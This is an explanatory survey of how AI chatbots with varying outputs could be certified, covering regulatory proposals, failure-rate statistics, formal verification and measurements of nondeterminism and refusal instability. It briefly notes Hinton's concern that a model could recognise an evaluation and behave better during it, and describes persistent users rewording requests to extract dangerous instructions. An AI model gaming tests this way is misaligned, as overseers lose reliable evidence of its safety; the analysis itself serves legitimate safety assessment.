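# Certifying AI systems whose outputs vary

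## What certification is and why varying outputs trouble it

A certificate is a formal statement, by an authorised body or the maker itself, that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. Governments have long relied on certificates for aircraft, medical devices and electrical goods, and the tests behind them mostly assume that a second laboratory testing the same article would get the same result. Chatbots and other systems that run on large language models fit this assumption poorly because they can answer the same question in different ways. Lawmakers who want to certify such systems must decide how far their rules can rely on repeatable behaviour, and what to rely on instead where it is missing.

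Interest in certifying AI revived strongly in 2026. In July Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for an American standards body to test "frontier" models, meaning the most capable ones. His essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* bases the design on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private, industry-funded organisation that polices Wall Street under federal oversight. Laboratories would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before its maker could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body at work before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). By August he had stepped back from running DeepMind day to day and was using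 the change to press for independent oversight, according to Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI's top table* (2026). In October, now as DeepMind's chair, he was still pressing for it at a summit in Dublin, where he spoke of balancing regulation against opportunity (The Irish Times, *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry*, 2026).

That same month Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research on neural networks underlies today's models, called for something stricter. The headline of Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026) describes it as an approval system like that of the FDA, the US Food and Drug Administration. A drug company needs the FDA's approval before it can sell a new medicine. Hinton put the cost of getting it at around a billion dollars and thought AI companies should face at least that kind of requirement, according to the Chinese news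 site 凤凰网 in *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). A longer account of the interview, 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), shows that he most wanted to change who bears the burden of proof. At present companies release a model and then watch what happens. Hinton would have the developer show why a system is safe enough, so that the public does not have to discover its dangers. He did not want to stop AI, and compared regulation more to a car's steering wheel than to its brakes.

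### Certificates, licences and liability

The issuer of a certificate vouches only that a given thing met a given list of requirements on a given date. In the European Union, many of these requirements come from technical standards, and *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes how those standards are written. The European Commission asks two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to turn the provisions of a law into testable clauses. National delegations draft the text, in which "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, and independent consultants check each clause against the law. When the Commission cites the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gains a "presumption of conformity". The company must still obey the law, but it no longer has to justify its own methods in detail.

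In conformity assessment, a maker or an outside body shows that a product meets the requirements. The European routes range from internal control, where the maker checks its own work, to full quality assurance, which involves a third party. Two products can therefore have the same legal standing even though a third party examined only one of them.

A company needs a licence to act at all, whereas lacking a certificate may only make it harder to find customers. Many laws make a certificate a condition of getting a licence. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter uses the term "approval regulation" for licensing in which a government requires a minimum of experiments and grants or withholds the licence based on the results. Carpenter (2024) doubts that simply copying this approach would suit frontier AI. Hassabis's plan starts as certification and would end close to licensing. Axios' *Behind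 the Curtain* (2026) presented it alongside the plans of two rivals. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency like the one that oversees aviation, with the power to block releases from the start. Sam Altman of OpenAI wants an international forum, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that certifies countries and companies.

Much of the political quarrel is over the veto rather than the testing. The Trump administration had publicly resisted anything like "an FDA for AI", though by July it had twice stepped in to restrict or delay access to new models. When reports appeared in May that the president was considering a veto over releases, the Washington Examiner editorial *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) objected that the same insistence on official approval had held back promising medicines. That objection applies to licences but not to voluntary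 certificates. Funding is a worry for both. Hassabis expects most of the money for his body to come from industry, and the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, has warned that an agency's funding model can leave it beholden to the companies it oversees.

Liability applies after an injury has happened. A court decides who caused the injury and makes that party pay, so nobody has to define a failure beforehand, and the court can deal with harms no regulator foresaw. But liability needs a claimant who knows of the injury and can trace it to its cause, and it comes too late to prevent that claimant's injury. A certifier acts earlier but has to know in advance what to look for.

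### Four properties behind the word "unpredictable"

People who call language models unpredictable may mean any of four things, and a certifier has to treat each one differently. For example, a user who takes lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, might ask a health chatbot whether she can also take ibuprofen. A sound answer tells her that the combination can strain the kidneys and that she should check with a pharmacist or doctor. The assessor checks whether the answer includes the warning, however it is worded.

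We can write the chatbot's answer as f(x, r, v), where x is the exact text the user typed, r is any randomness in the computation, and v is the system version. The assessor's verdict on the answer, J, is either "warning given" or "warning missing". Each property concerns a change in one of x, r or v.

*Repeatability* means that the output stays the same when r changes but x and v do not. Language models usually lack it, because the software calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text and then draws one at random according to those probabilities. A user may therefore ask the same question twice and get the warning only once. Engineers can remove this variation by fixing the random numbers and controlling the hardware and software versions. However, Bisconti and Galisai point out that these controls often fail to reproduce the conditions of real service, where there are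 many machines and the load shifts.

*Robustness* concerns changes to x that should not matter. The user might instead write, "My back is killing me and I'm on lisinopril. Is some ibuprofen OK?" The medical question is the same, so J should not change.

*Predictability on new inputs* concerns changes to x that matter. Suppose she adds that she also takes a water tablet. The three drugs together are harder on the kidneys than ibuprofen and lisinopril alone, so the right answer is firmer. An assessor who has seen the chatbot handle a thousand questions about pairs of drugs would like to forecast J for this trio and to know roughly how often such forecasts are wrong. This property depends on what the assessor knows about the system as well as on the system itself.

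*Stability under updates* means that J still holds when v changes, for example when the maker retrains the chatbot overnight and the user asks her first question again. Bisconti and Galisai observe that makers update models so often that a single evaluation at launch cannot be enough, while a full evaluation after every change may cost too much. They want standards to state which changes require a formal reassessment. A more basic difficulty is defining v. The drug sold in a pharmacy is the same molecule that passed the trial, but a chatbot combines a model with hidden instructions, safety filters and perhaps a search tool, and the maker can change any of these separately. Carpenter lists the difficulty of defining the regulated product among the ways approval regulation fits AI poorly.

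A system can have some of these four properties without the others, and it is easy to build one that is perfectly repeatable but that nobody can predict. SHA-256, a function that computers use to fingerprint files, always returns the same 64 characters for the same file. Changing one letter in the file produces a fingerprint that looks unrelated to the first, and no one can predict it without computing it. A chatbot with its random numbers fixed could be a milder case. It would always give the same answer to the same text, but it might give a different answer if the user added a comma.

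Fixing the random numbers may not even make the chatbot safer. If it normally leaves out the warning once in fifty tries, about 200 of 10,000 people who type the identical question will not see the warning. With the random numbers fixed, all 10,000 get the same answer, so either everyone sees the warning or nobody does. An assessor who asks that exact question will learn which, but she will learn very little about other wordings, because the result for each could again be either one.

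Conversely, nobody can repeat a throw of a die at will, yet over 6,000 throws the share of sixes will be close to one in six. Bisconti and Galisai rely on this kind of regularity when they propose redefining reproducibility as "stability of measured properties under controlled variation" instead of requiring identical outputs. A laboratory would take a baseline with everything fixed, then deliberately vary the random numbers, the hardware and the phrasing, and report how much the safety measurements changed, with confidence intervals. For the chatbot, this would mean counting warnings over many runs and ignoring differences in style. Drug trials work in a similar way, since patients respond differently to the same tablet and the FDA judges rates. Unlike the chatbot, though, the tablet itself does not change.

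A certificate of this kind needs a *failure rate*, which is the share of uses in which the system does something the rules define as a failure. That rate has meaning only for a stated range of users, inputs and conditions, called the *operational domain*. For the chatbot, a certificate might state that one named version omits a required warning in fewer than one in a thousand answers to adults asking in English about non-prescription painkillers. The wording of the domain would determine whether it covers a question about three drugs.

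### What a rule can attach to

Regulators can set rules for single outputs, test scores, how the developer works, or incidents after release.

A rule about individual outputs might forbid the chatbot from ever approving ibuprofen for this user without the warning. Such a rule works only if someone can describe a bad answer in advance, precisely enough for a person or a program to recognise one, and the maker can prevent every such answer or intercept it before the user reads it. The maker can hardly promise that from testing alone if the system chooses its words by random sampling.

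Certifying a score on a test suite (a fixed or sampled set of cases with scoring rules and a pass mark) is less demanding, because it tolerates some failures. It assumes that the cases resemble what people will really ask and that the system behaves in use as it did under test. Hassabis's standards body would work mainly in this way. It would replace its tests perhaps every quarter and in time write its own, keeping them from the laboratories so that no one could tune a model to the questions. Secrecy helps less against a model that recognises a test and behaves better during it. Hinton raised this possibility in his October interview. According to 虎嗅网, he feared that training by reward could teach a clever enough system how to pass an evaluation.

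Process certification examines the organisation rather than the system's answers. It assumes that good procedures lead to safer systems and that an auditor can tell whether staff actually follow them. In the scheme that Bisconti and Galisai propose, the provider lists hazards, ties each one to a control and a check, and maintains an "assurance case", a written argument from evidence to claims, which it revises when the model changes. This suits a product that keeps changing, because the certificate need not lapse with each update. The danger is that certification becomes a paperwork exercise. The AI Now Institute has warned that FDA-style oversight of AI could decline into "check-box certification" and draw attention away from existing enforcement powers.

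Regulators who rely on incident reports wait for records of harms and near misses from systems in use. They assume that somebody will notice the harm, connect it with the system and report it, and that society can bear the first cases while regulators learn from them. At the Dublin summit, the co-founder of DeepMind described recent incidents as "early warning shots", in the words of The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026). Regulators who take this approach have to hope that most incidents are of that kind. In 2024, the AI Now Institute judged that most AI enforcement took place after products had reached the market.

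Actual proposals combine these. Hassabis would also encourage laboratories to vet key staff and publish technical details, which are process measures, and would have them repair critical vulnerabilities after release. Bisconti and Galisai want tamper-proof logs so that investigators can reconstruct what a system did. Combining them makes sense if the assumptions fail in different circumstances, though whether they do is an empirical question.

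### Visible and diffuse harm

Suppose the user gets an answer without the warning, takes ibuprofen for two weeks and is hospitalized with kidney failure. Her family finds the conversation on her phone. This is a *visible harm*, one with an identifiable victim, a specific time and an apparent cause. Now suppose the chatbot always gives the warning but words it a little too lightly, and kidney injuries among a million users on such drugs rise from 2,000 to 2,200 a year. Nobody can identify the 200 additional victims. This is a *diffuse harm*, an injury spread over many people or a long time, which only aggregate figures can reveal.

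A statistician with national data and a reliable baseline would notice an extra 200 cases in a year that would normally have 2,000, because chance alone moves that total up or down by only about 45 if the cases occur independently. A hospital that normally treats 20 such patients a year would see 22, well within the usual fluctuation of four or five. No doctor there would have any reason to file a report, and no patient would have grounds to sue.

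Visible harm has shaped approval regimes before. The American law that empowered the FDA to review drugs before sale came one year after a public scandal, and Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* credits the scandal with turning science into policy. Whether harm is visible matters for certification because a certificate can cover only failures that someone has defined and can detect. Hassabis's essay lists cybersecurity, biological threats, evasion of safeguards and deception as things to test, along with unspecified "other high-risk domains". Bias and manipulation tend to cause diffuse harm and are harder to put into a standard. Bisconti and Galisai note that they depend on context and need to be tested with whole scenarios rather than a single score. Carpenter adds the case of "Knightian uncertainty", where nobody knows enough about a possible harm to give it a probability,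 let alone set a pass mark. The health chatbot shows that a failure can go undetected even without such uncertainty. If the scoring rules check only whether the kidney warning is present, a version that always gives it slightly too little emphasis gets full marks.

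## Mathematical arguments: how much testing can prove

A rule that one question must always produce the kidney warning does not cover the millions of other questions that users will ask the health chatbot. A limit on the failure rate covers those too. It allows the chatbot to omit a required warning in at most a share p of its answers within the operational domain. Nobody can read every answer, so the assessor has to test a random sample and work out what it proves about the rest.

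### The 3/p rule

Suppose the chatbot's true failure rate is exactly p. A question drawn at random from the domain then gets a sound answer with probability 1 − p, and n questions drawn independently all get sound answers with probability (1 − p)^n. A worse chatbot has an even smaller chance of such a clean run. The assessor wants n to be so large that a chatbot at the limit would rarely get through, and by convention "rarely" means at most 5% of the time:

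(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3 and, when p is small, the denominator is about −p, so n is about 3/p. For a limit of one failure in 1,000, the exact figure is 2,995 questions without a failure. For one in a million, it is just under three million. For 99% confidence instead of 95%, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The 5% is the chance that a chatbot right at the limit passes the test. The chance that a passing chatbot is over the limit is a different number, and it depends on how many of the chatbots that makers submit are over it.

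Makers will find it hard to pass a test that allows no failures. A chatbot that fails once in 2,000 answers fails half as often as the rule allows, yet it would get through 2,995 questions without a failure only 22% of the time. At one failure in 10,000, it would pass 74% of the time. The assessor can allow a single failure if she lengthens the test to about 4,740 questions. For any number of failures, she can use the Clopper-Pearson interval, published in 1934. Given k failures in n tests, its upper end is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time (or whatever error the assessor accepts).

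She has to set the test length and the permitted number of failures in advance, and limit retakes. If a maker submits 20 versions that are all exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) addresses this problem for developers who test N different instructions for a model that screens malicious inputs and keep the ones that pass. The remedy is to divide the permitted error by N. With 20 candidates and a limit of one in 1,000, each candidate would need about 5,990 clean tests, roughly double the original number.

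### Many users, and one persistent user

A small failure rate can still produce many failures. If people hold ten million conversations a day with the chatbot and it fails in one out of 1,000, it fails 10,000 times a day. At one in a million, it fails ten times a day, or about 3,650 times a year. Whether that is tolerable depends on how a failure affects the person concerned, so it can't be decided by running more tests.

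An average failure rate is also a poor measure of the risk from a user who keeps trying. The probability of at least one failure in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of causing a failure, someone who tries 100 times has a 9.5% chance of causing at least one, and someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance. A short program can send a thousand requests in minutes. To keep the risk over 1,000 attempts below 5%, the failure rate would have to be under about one in 19,500, and demonstrating that would take about 58,000 tests without a failure.

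Even this calculation assumes that the persistent user draws questions at random from the same pool as everyone else. A person trying to extract dangerous instructions will reword the request after each refusal and learn from each result. That person's questions come from a different population, so the average over ordinary users puts no useful limit on their success.

### One failure in a billion hours

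Engineers ran into the limits of testing long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a typical requirement for aircraft control, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in about ten billion hours. Testing one copy would take an average of 1.14 million years to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Estimating the failure rate properly would take even longer, because a single failure provides very little evidence of the rate.

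Butler and Finelli also examined a shortcut in which programmers remove bugs as they find them and a statistical model extrapolates the falling failure rate. For one program from an earlier experiment, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet an aircraft-grade requirement, and that finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with a Bayesian argument. An observer who starts with no opinion about the software, and sees it run for t hours without failure, should give even odds that it will run for another t hours. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours therefore require a billion hours of failure-free testing. (The 3/p rule, which is set at 95% confidence, would require three billion.) Less testing is enough only if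 the observer already believes strongly that the software is reliable, and then most of the final confidence comes from that belief. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that a good development process could justify such a belief. If all n systems built with a method have succeeded, an observer who had no prior knowledge of the method should put the chance that the next one succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%, far below the confidence that people want in a flight control system.

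According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, but a later part of the standard recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

The argument came to AI through self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) took the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles as its benchmark. By the 3/p rule, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they meet it, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take the same fleet 400 years, or 8.8 billion miles. A few million miles would be enough to test a claim about injuries, because they are far more common than deaths.

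The number of years depends heavily on the size of the fleet. One contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, asked why anyone should assume only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour on 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years and 275 million in little more than five months. This is a fair objection to the 400-year figure, but customers would probably already own the cars in a fleet that large. The evidence would then arrive after release, and Hinton wants it before. Strigini (2025) defended the original argument in the same discussion and named its main assumption, that neither the system nor the way people use it changes while the miles accumulate.

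Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but that engineers can test quickly. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, engineers could show aircraft-grade reliability in 16 days. Chatbots can also be tested faster than cars or flight controls, because a laboratory can run thousands of conversations at once, so running three million is feasible. But somebody has to decide whether each answer was right. At a minute per answer, a person could judge 2,995 answers in 50 hours. Three million would take 50,000 hours, or about 28 years of full-time work.

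### Where the assumptions can fail

The first assumption is that the samples are independent. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies control programs trained by trial and error, resets its simulator to a random state before every run so that nothing carries over from the last one. For a chatbot, the assessor would open a new conversation each time and switch off any memory. She must also avoid writing 3,000 questions by filling names into 30 templates, because the chatbot is likely to pass or fail questions from the same template together.

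Asking one question many times is an extreme case of the same mistake. Let q(x) be the chance that the chatbot fails on the exact wording x. The failure rate p is the average of q(x) over all the wordings that people send, but repeating one wording measures only a single q(x). Suppose 1% of wordings always produce a bad answer and the others never do. An assessor who picks one wording and repeats it 2,995 times has a 99% chance of seeing no failure. She would then conclude that the failure rate is below 0.1%, when it is actually 1%. If she tried 300 wordings ten times each, her 3,000 answers would provide only as much evidence as 300, enough to support an upper limit of 1%. Repeats are as good as new wordings only when all wordings fail equally often, and she cannot know that without trying many wordings.

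Conversely, a chatbot with no randomness still needs testing on a large sample of prompts. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting errors in text written by language models, uses a setting that makes the model always pick the most likely next fragment of text. Its results still have a margin of error because its 180 prompts are only a sample. A model that gets all 180 right could still fail on about 2% of such prompts.

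The calculation also assumes that the system does not change. Repairing a fault may introduce a new one, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse the new one could be. They saw no way to rule this out except another long run without failure. Strictly, then, every update to the chatbot restarts the count. A maker that updates weekly would need 2,995 new questions a week for a limit of one in 1,000, which is burdensome but manageable, and three million a week for a limit of one in a million.

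The certificate also holds only while the mix of uses stays the same. Suppose that 99% of questions to the chatbot are routine and it fails on one in 2,000 of these, while 1% concern three drugs at once and it fails on one in 50. Overall it fails about once in 1,440 answers, so it qualifies for a certificate of at most one failure in 1,000. If questions about three drugs then grow to 5% of the total, perhaps because the maker advertises to older people, the rate rises to about one in 680. The certificate is now wrong, even though the chatbot has not changed. Littlewood and Strigini considered it a truism that the same operating system is much more reliable at some sites than at others, and they knew of no way to convert a result from one environment to another. An assessor can reduce this problem by certifying each group of questions separately, but each group then needs a full-sized test.

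Finally, a person or a program has to recognise the failures. If an automatic checker misses one bad answer in five at random, the assessor can compensate by raising the number of tests from 2,995 to about 3,750. If it always misses a certain kind of bad answer, such as one with a warning that is present but too faint, running more tests will not reveal those failures. Checkers can also count acceptable answers as failures. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, asked a model for software to break into a neighbour's Wi-Fi and counted an answer as harmful if it named any of three packages. This rule also counted answers that began by pointing out that such hacking is illegal. Somebody has to judge whether those answers are failures before the mathematics can be applied.

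### Proofs, noise and calibrated referrals

Engineers can sometimes prove that a small neural network has a property, instead of testing a sample of inputs. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a family of networks of about 300 artificial neurons each for preventing collisions between aircraft. The engineer states a property such as "for every input within a distance ε of this one, the network gives the same advice". A program called a solver then either proves that no counterexample exists or finds one. A proof of this property covers every input within that distance, including any an attacker might choose.

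The computation needed for a proof rises steeply with the size of the network. In networks of this type each neuron is either on or off for a given input, so 300 neurons have 2^300 possible combinations, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Solvers can rule out most of these in bulk, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, tried to calculate the exact share of inputs on which a network breaks a given rule. The calculation had not finished after 24 hours on five ACAS Xu networks. Language models are far larger, with billions of adjustable parameters. Even with unlimited computing power, someone would have to express "gives an adequate kidney warning" as a mathematical condition on the model's output. Littlewood and Strigini add that a proof applies to a formal description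 of a system and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones.

*Randomised smoothing*, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter set out in 2019, gives up the exact proof but keeps some protection against attackers. It works for programs that sort images into categories. The program makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, classifies all of them and returns the most common label. A small change to the original image shifts this cloud of noisy copies only slightly. If the majority was large, the shift cannot overturn it. More exactly, if the noise has standard deviation σ and a noisy copy gets the leading label with probability at least a, where a is more than one half, no change smaller than

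R = σ × Φ⁻¹(a)

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The value of a comes from sampling. If 1,000 noisy copies out of 1,000 get the same label, the 3/p rule says that a is at least 0.997, which makes R about 2.75σ.

The guarantee holds for even the worst change within that distance, so it is stronger than an average failure rate. But it covers only one image at a time, and adding more noise makes the program less accurate. It also relies on a measure of distance that suits pixels better than language, since a paraphrase may replace every word of a question without changing its meaning, while deleting "not" reverses it.

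*Conformal risk control* changes how the system behaves until its failure rate is low enough. Suppose the chatbot gives each of its draft answers a confidence score and sends the user to a pharmacist whenever the score is below a threshold. The assessor collects n questions with known correct answers. For each possible threshold she counts k, the number of bad answers that users would have seen, with a referral counting as no failure. She then picks the lowest threshold at which

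(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the tolerated failure rate. With 999 questions and a tolerated rate of 1%, she can accept up to nine bad answers. The next question then has at most a 1% chance of getting a bad answer, provided that it comes from the same population as the 999.

That 1% is an average over all the sets of 999 questions she might have drawn, so an unlucky set could leave her with a worse chatbot. *COIN* (2025) gives a firmer guarantee for systems that answer some questions and decline others, by using the Clopper-Pearson upper limit at the chosen threshold. With either method, a regulator would also need to limit the number of referrals, because a useless chatbot that sends everyone to the pharmacist never fails by this definition.

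Most certificates now offered for language models are Clopper-Pearson intervals over a stated population of prompts. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for describing such populations. An assessor might arrange related questions in a network and let the program follow random paths through it, so that each path becomes a conversation. The program draws conversations independently, runs the model on each and calculates the interval from the number of failures. Defining the operational domain in code improves on describing it in a sentence, because a second laboratory can read the code and run it again.

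Using this language, Chaudhary and colleagues found with 95% confidence that a small model, Qwen-3 (4B), had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information. They also found that Qwen-VL, a model that interprets images, gave unsafe or incorrect advice on turning right in the rain at least 90% of the time. Failure rates this high are easy to establish because a modest sample contains many failures. Establishing a very low rate still takes 3/p tests. The 24% figure applies to a set of prompts designed to extract the information and would be different for ordinary users.

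Nazeri and colleagues studied how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to a single prompt. Because a model builds its answer fragment by fragment, the possible answers form a tree, and the probability of any answer is the product of the probabilities along its branch. They searched the tree for harmful branches, guided by patterns in the model's internal activity, and added up the probabilities of those they found. The sum can never exceed the true probability of harm, however many harmful branches the search misses. When they asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of a bomb, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers and showed only that the probability of harm was between zero and about 5%. With the same amount of computing, the guided search proved that the probability was above zero, and the best lower bound was six in ten million.

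This is enough to reject the model under a rule that allows no failures. Rejecting a model on this basis may be too strict, because one of the lower bounds Nazeri and colleagues report for another model, Phi-4, is below one in 10^33, and at that rate no user would ever see the answer. To apply a rule that permits a small failure rate, the assessor needs an upper bound, which the guided search does not improve. Nazeri and colleagues also leave the extension from one prompt to a whole population for future work.

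### A tolerated failure rate set by the regulator

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) builds these ideas into a complete certification procedure. Levy and Perl object that no major AI law sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk (China's pass marks for chatbots are a partial exception). They propose splitting certification into two stages so that engineers do not set that limit by default.

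In the first stage, a public authority fixes the tolerated failure probability, δ, and the range of input variations the system must withstand, ε. Levy and Perl compare choosing δ to setting a speed limit, which implies that society accepts some accidents in exchange for mobility. They want the authority to publish the figure and its reasons before any testing begins, so that people the system may harm can contest it. This seems to be the strongest part of the proposal, and it does not depend on which statistical tool is used afterward.

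In the second stage, the developer uses two tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to estimate the actual failure probability without looking inside the system. Levy and Perl illustrate this with a car's emergency brake that must detect pedestrians, although they report no test of a real brake. The developer draws n images in which the system correctly detects a pedestrian. For each image, RoMA creates many variants within ε, for example with glare, lens scratches or sensor noise. It records the highest confidence score the system gives to any wrong label, and a high score means the system came close to a mistake.

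RoMA next uses a standard statistical test to check whether these scores follow a bell curve. If they do not, it transforms them and checks again. Once the scores fit the curve, RoMA calculates the probability that a score will cross the failure threshold. gRoMA averages the results for all n images and adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample average can differ from the true one. Levy and Perl weight each type of disturbance by how often drivers encounter it. The system gets its certificate if the resulting upper bound is at most δ.

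For the brake, Levy and Perl set δ at one failure in a billion hours, a figure borrowed from aviation. They say the developer can calculate the necessary n in advance, but they do not give it. If each image's result can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2.3 billion billion images for a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence. If the results all lay within a range of one thousandth, it would still require 2.3 trillion. Levy and Perl concede that the inequality is conservative. In the experiment that introduced gRoMA, Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) used 100 images per category and accepted a margin of 5%, which is 50 million times as large as one in a billion.

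The units also don't match, because the limit is per hour but the tools estimate a probability per image. A camera taking ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour. If any one misread image could cause a failure, and mistakes were independent, the limit per image would be about one in 36 trillion. Butler and Finelli make this conversion for aircraft software, but Levy and Perl compare the per-image probability directly with the hourly limit of one in a billion.

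RoMA can produce such tiny probabilities from a modest number of variants only because it relies on the bell curve. On that curve, a one-in-a-billion event lies six standard deviations from the average, but a thousand variants will seldom include one more than four standard deviations away. The statistical check can therefore confirm the curve's shape only within the range of the data, while the estimate depends on its shape further out. Levy and Perl recognise a related danger, that sampling may miss a narrow group of inputs on which the system fails badly, leading to the certification of an unsafe system. They also exclude deliberate attacks from the certificate.

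Levy, Ashrov and Katz cite a comparison with exact calculation as evidence that RoMA is accurate. On small networks where they could compute the true failure rate, RoMA's estimates were within one percentage point of it. That is accurate enough for choosing between two networks, but not for certifying a failure rate of one in 1,000, which is a tenth of a percentage point. In one case the true failure rate was 10.6% and RoMA's estimate was 9.6%, which made the network look safer than it was.

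Language models fit the procedure less well. Levy, Ashrov and Katz tested two versions of BERT, a small model by current standards, trained to label sentences as positive or negative. When they replaced words with similar ones, the scores followed a bell curve for 82% of sentences with one version and 75% with the other. When they introduced typing errors, the scores did not follow the curve even after transformation, so the formal guarantee no longer applied. The estimates were still close. For the better version, RoMA estimated that 94.4% of typing errors were harmless, and a check of every possible single-letter error gave 94.6%. But checking every case is only possible when there are few of them, and a chatbot that writes free text does not produce a score for each of two labels.

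Levy and Perl suggest two options when the bell curve does not fit. The developer can check every input in a small domain, which quickly becomes impractical, or narrow the domain until the curve fits again and declare the rest uncertified. They accept that high-risk uses may need full coverage. If the developer narrows the domain, the certificate covers what the statistical method can handle rather than what users need. If a chatbot lets people describe their back pain in their own words, typing errors included, most of what they write could be uncertified.

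## Laboratory measurements: how repeatable model behaviour is

An assessor who has tested the health chatbot on 2,995 questions wants to know whether she would get the same result tomorrow. Researchers can find out by repeating a test and changing only one thing, such as the random numbers, the wording of the questions or the version of the model.

### The same question twice

Most of the variation that users notice comes from random sampling, which engineers adjust with a setting called the *temperature*. Temperature 1 leaves the model's probabilities as they are, and lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens (fragments of text). At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token. The same question often gets different answers even at this setting, although picking tokens this way involves no chance.

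The variation starts with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so a total can depend on the order in which they add the numbers. If a machine that keeps three digits adds 4 to 1,230 and then adds another 4, it rounds back to 1,230 both times. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238 and rounds that to 1,240. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the American AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example of eight numbers with 102 different totals, depending on the order. Such differences are usually tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can decide which one the software picks, and the rest of the answer builds on that choice.

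The order of the additions depends on how many requests the server is handling, because it processes them in batches. With a large batch, each core can add up one request's numbers from start to finish. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and then combine the partial totals, which changes the order. The same question about ibuprofen may therefore get a different answer at three in the morning than at noon. Many engineers had thought the order varied because a chip's cores work in parallel and finish at unpredictable moments. Thinking Machines showed that this is not the cause when a model writes an answer. The same large multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one chip, gave exactly the same result each time.

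Thinking Machines gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

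The fix slows the model down. In a separate test with a smaller model, a server needed 26 seconds for 1,000 short answers with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds after some tuning. Thinking Machines had put little effort into optimisation, so the slowdown may well shrink. The guarantee also holds only for one combination of hardware and software, because a different chip may add numbers in a different order. An outside laboratory would therefore need the maker's exact set-up as well as the model. Bisconti and Galisai want standards to require something close to this: makers would supply a packaged test environment and declare which components are not deterministic.

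Queens is part of New York City, so both versions of Feynman's birthplace are correct. An assessor cares more about whether the verdict changes. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four small open models on 876 harmful requests. Each model answered each request 20 times, using every combination of four temperatures and five random seeds (starting values for the random numbers). Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

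| Model | Requests whose label changed in 5 runs at temperature 0 | In 5 runs at temperature 1 | In all 20 runs | Share of answers that were refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% | 92.5% |

Some of these changes came from the judge, which also used random sampling. For 154 requests, Qwen 2.5 wrote the same text five times at temperature 0, yet the judge labelled that text inconsistently for nine of them. A second judge also labelled answers from two of the models. When Larsen kept only the answers on which both judges agreed, the share of requests with a changing label fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Many of the remaining changes were between refusal and partial help. If the scoring treats those two as equally safe, the average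 share for all four models falls from 24.9% to 11.4%.

The variation was also concentrated in certain subjects. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers got the same label. By that standard, 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted text were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. Answers seem to vary most where developers have not settled what the model should do, which suggests that clearer rules in training would reduce the variation.

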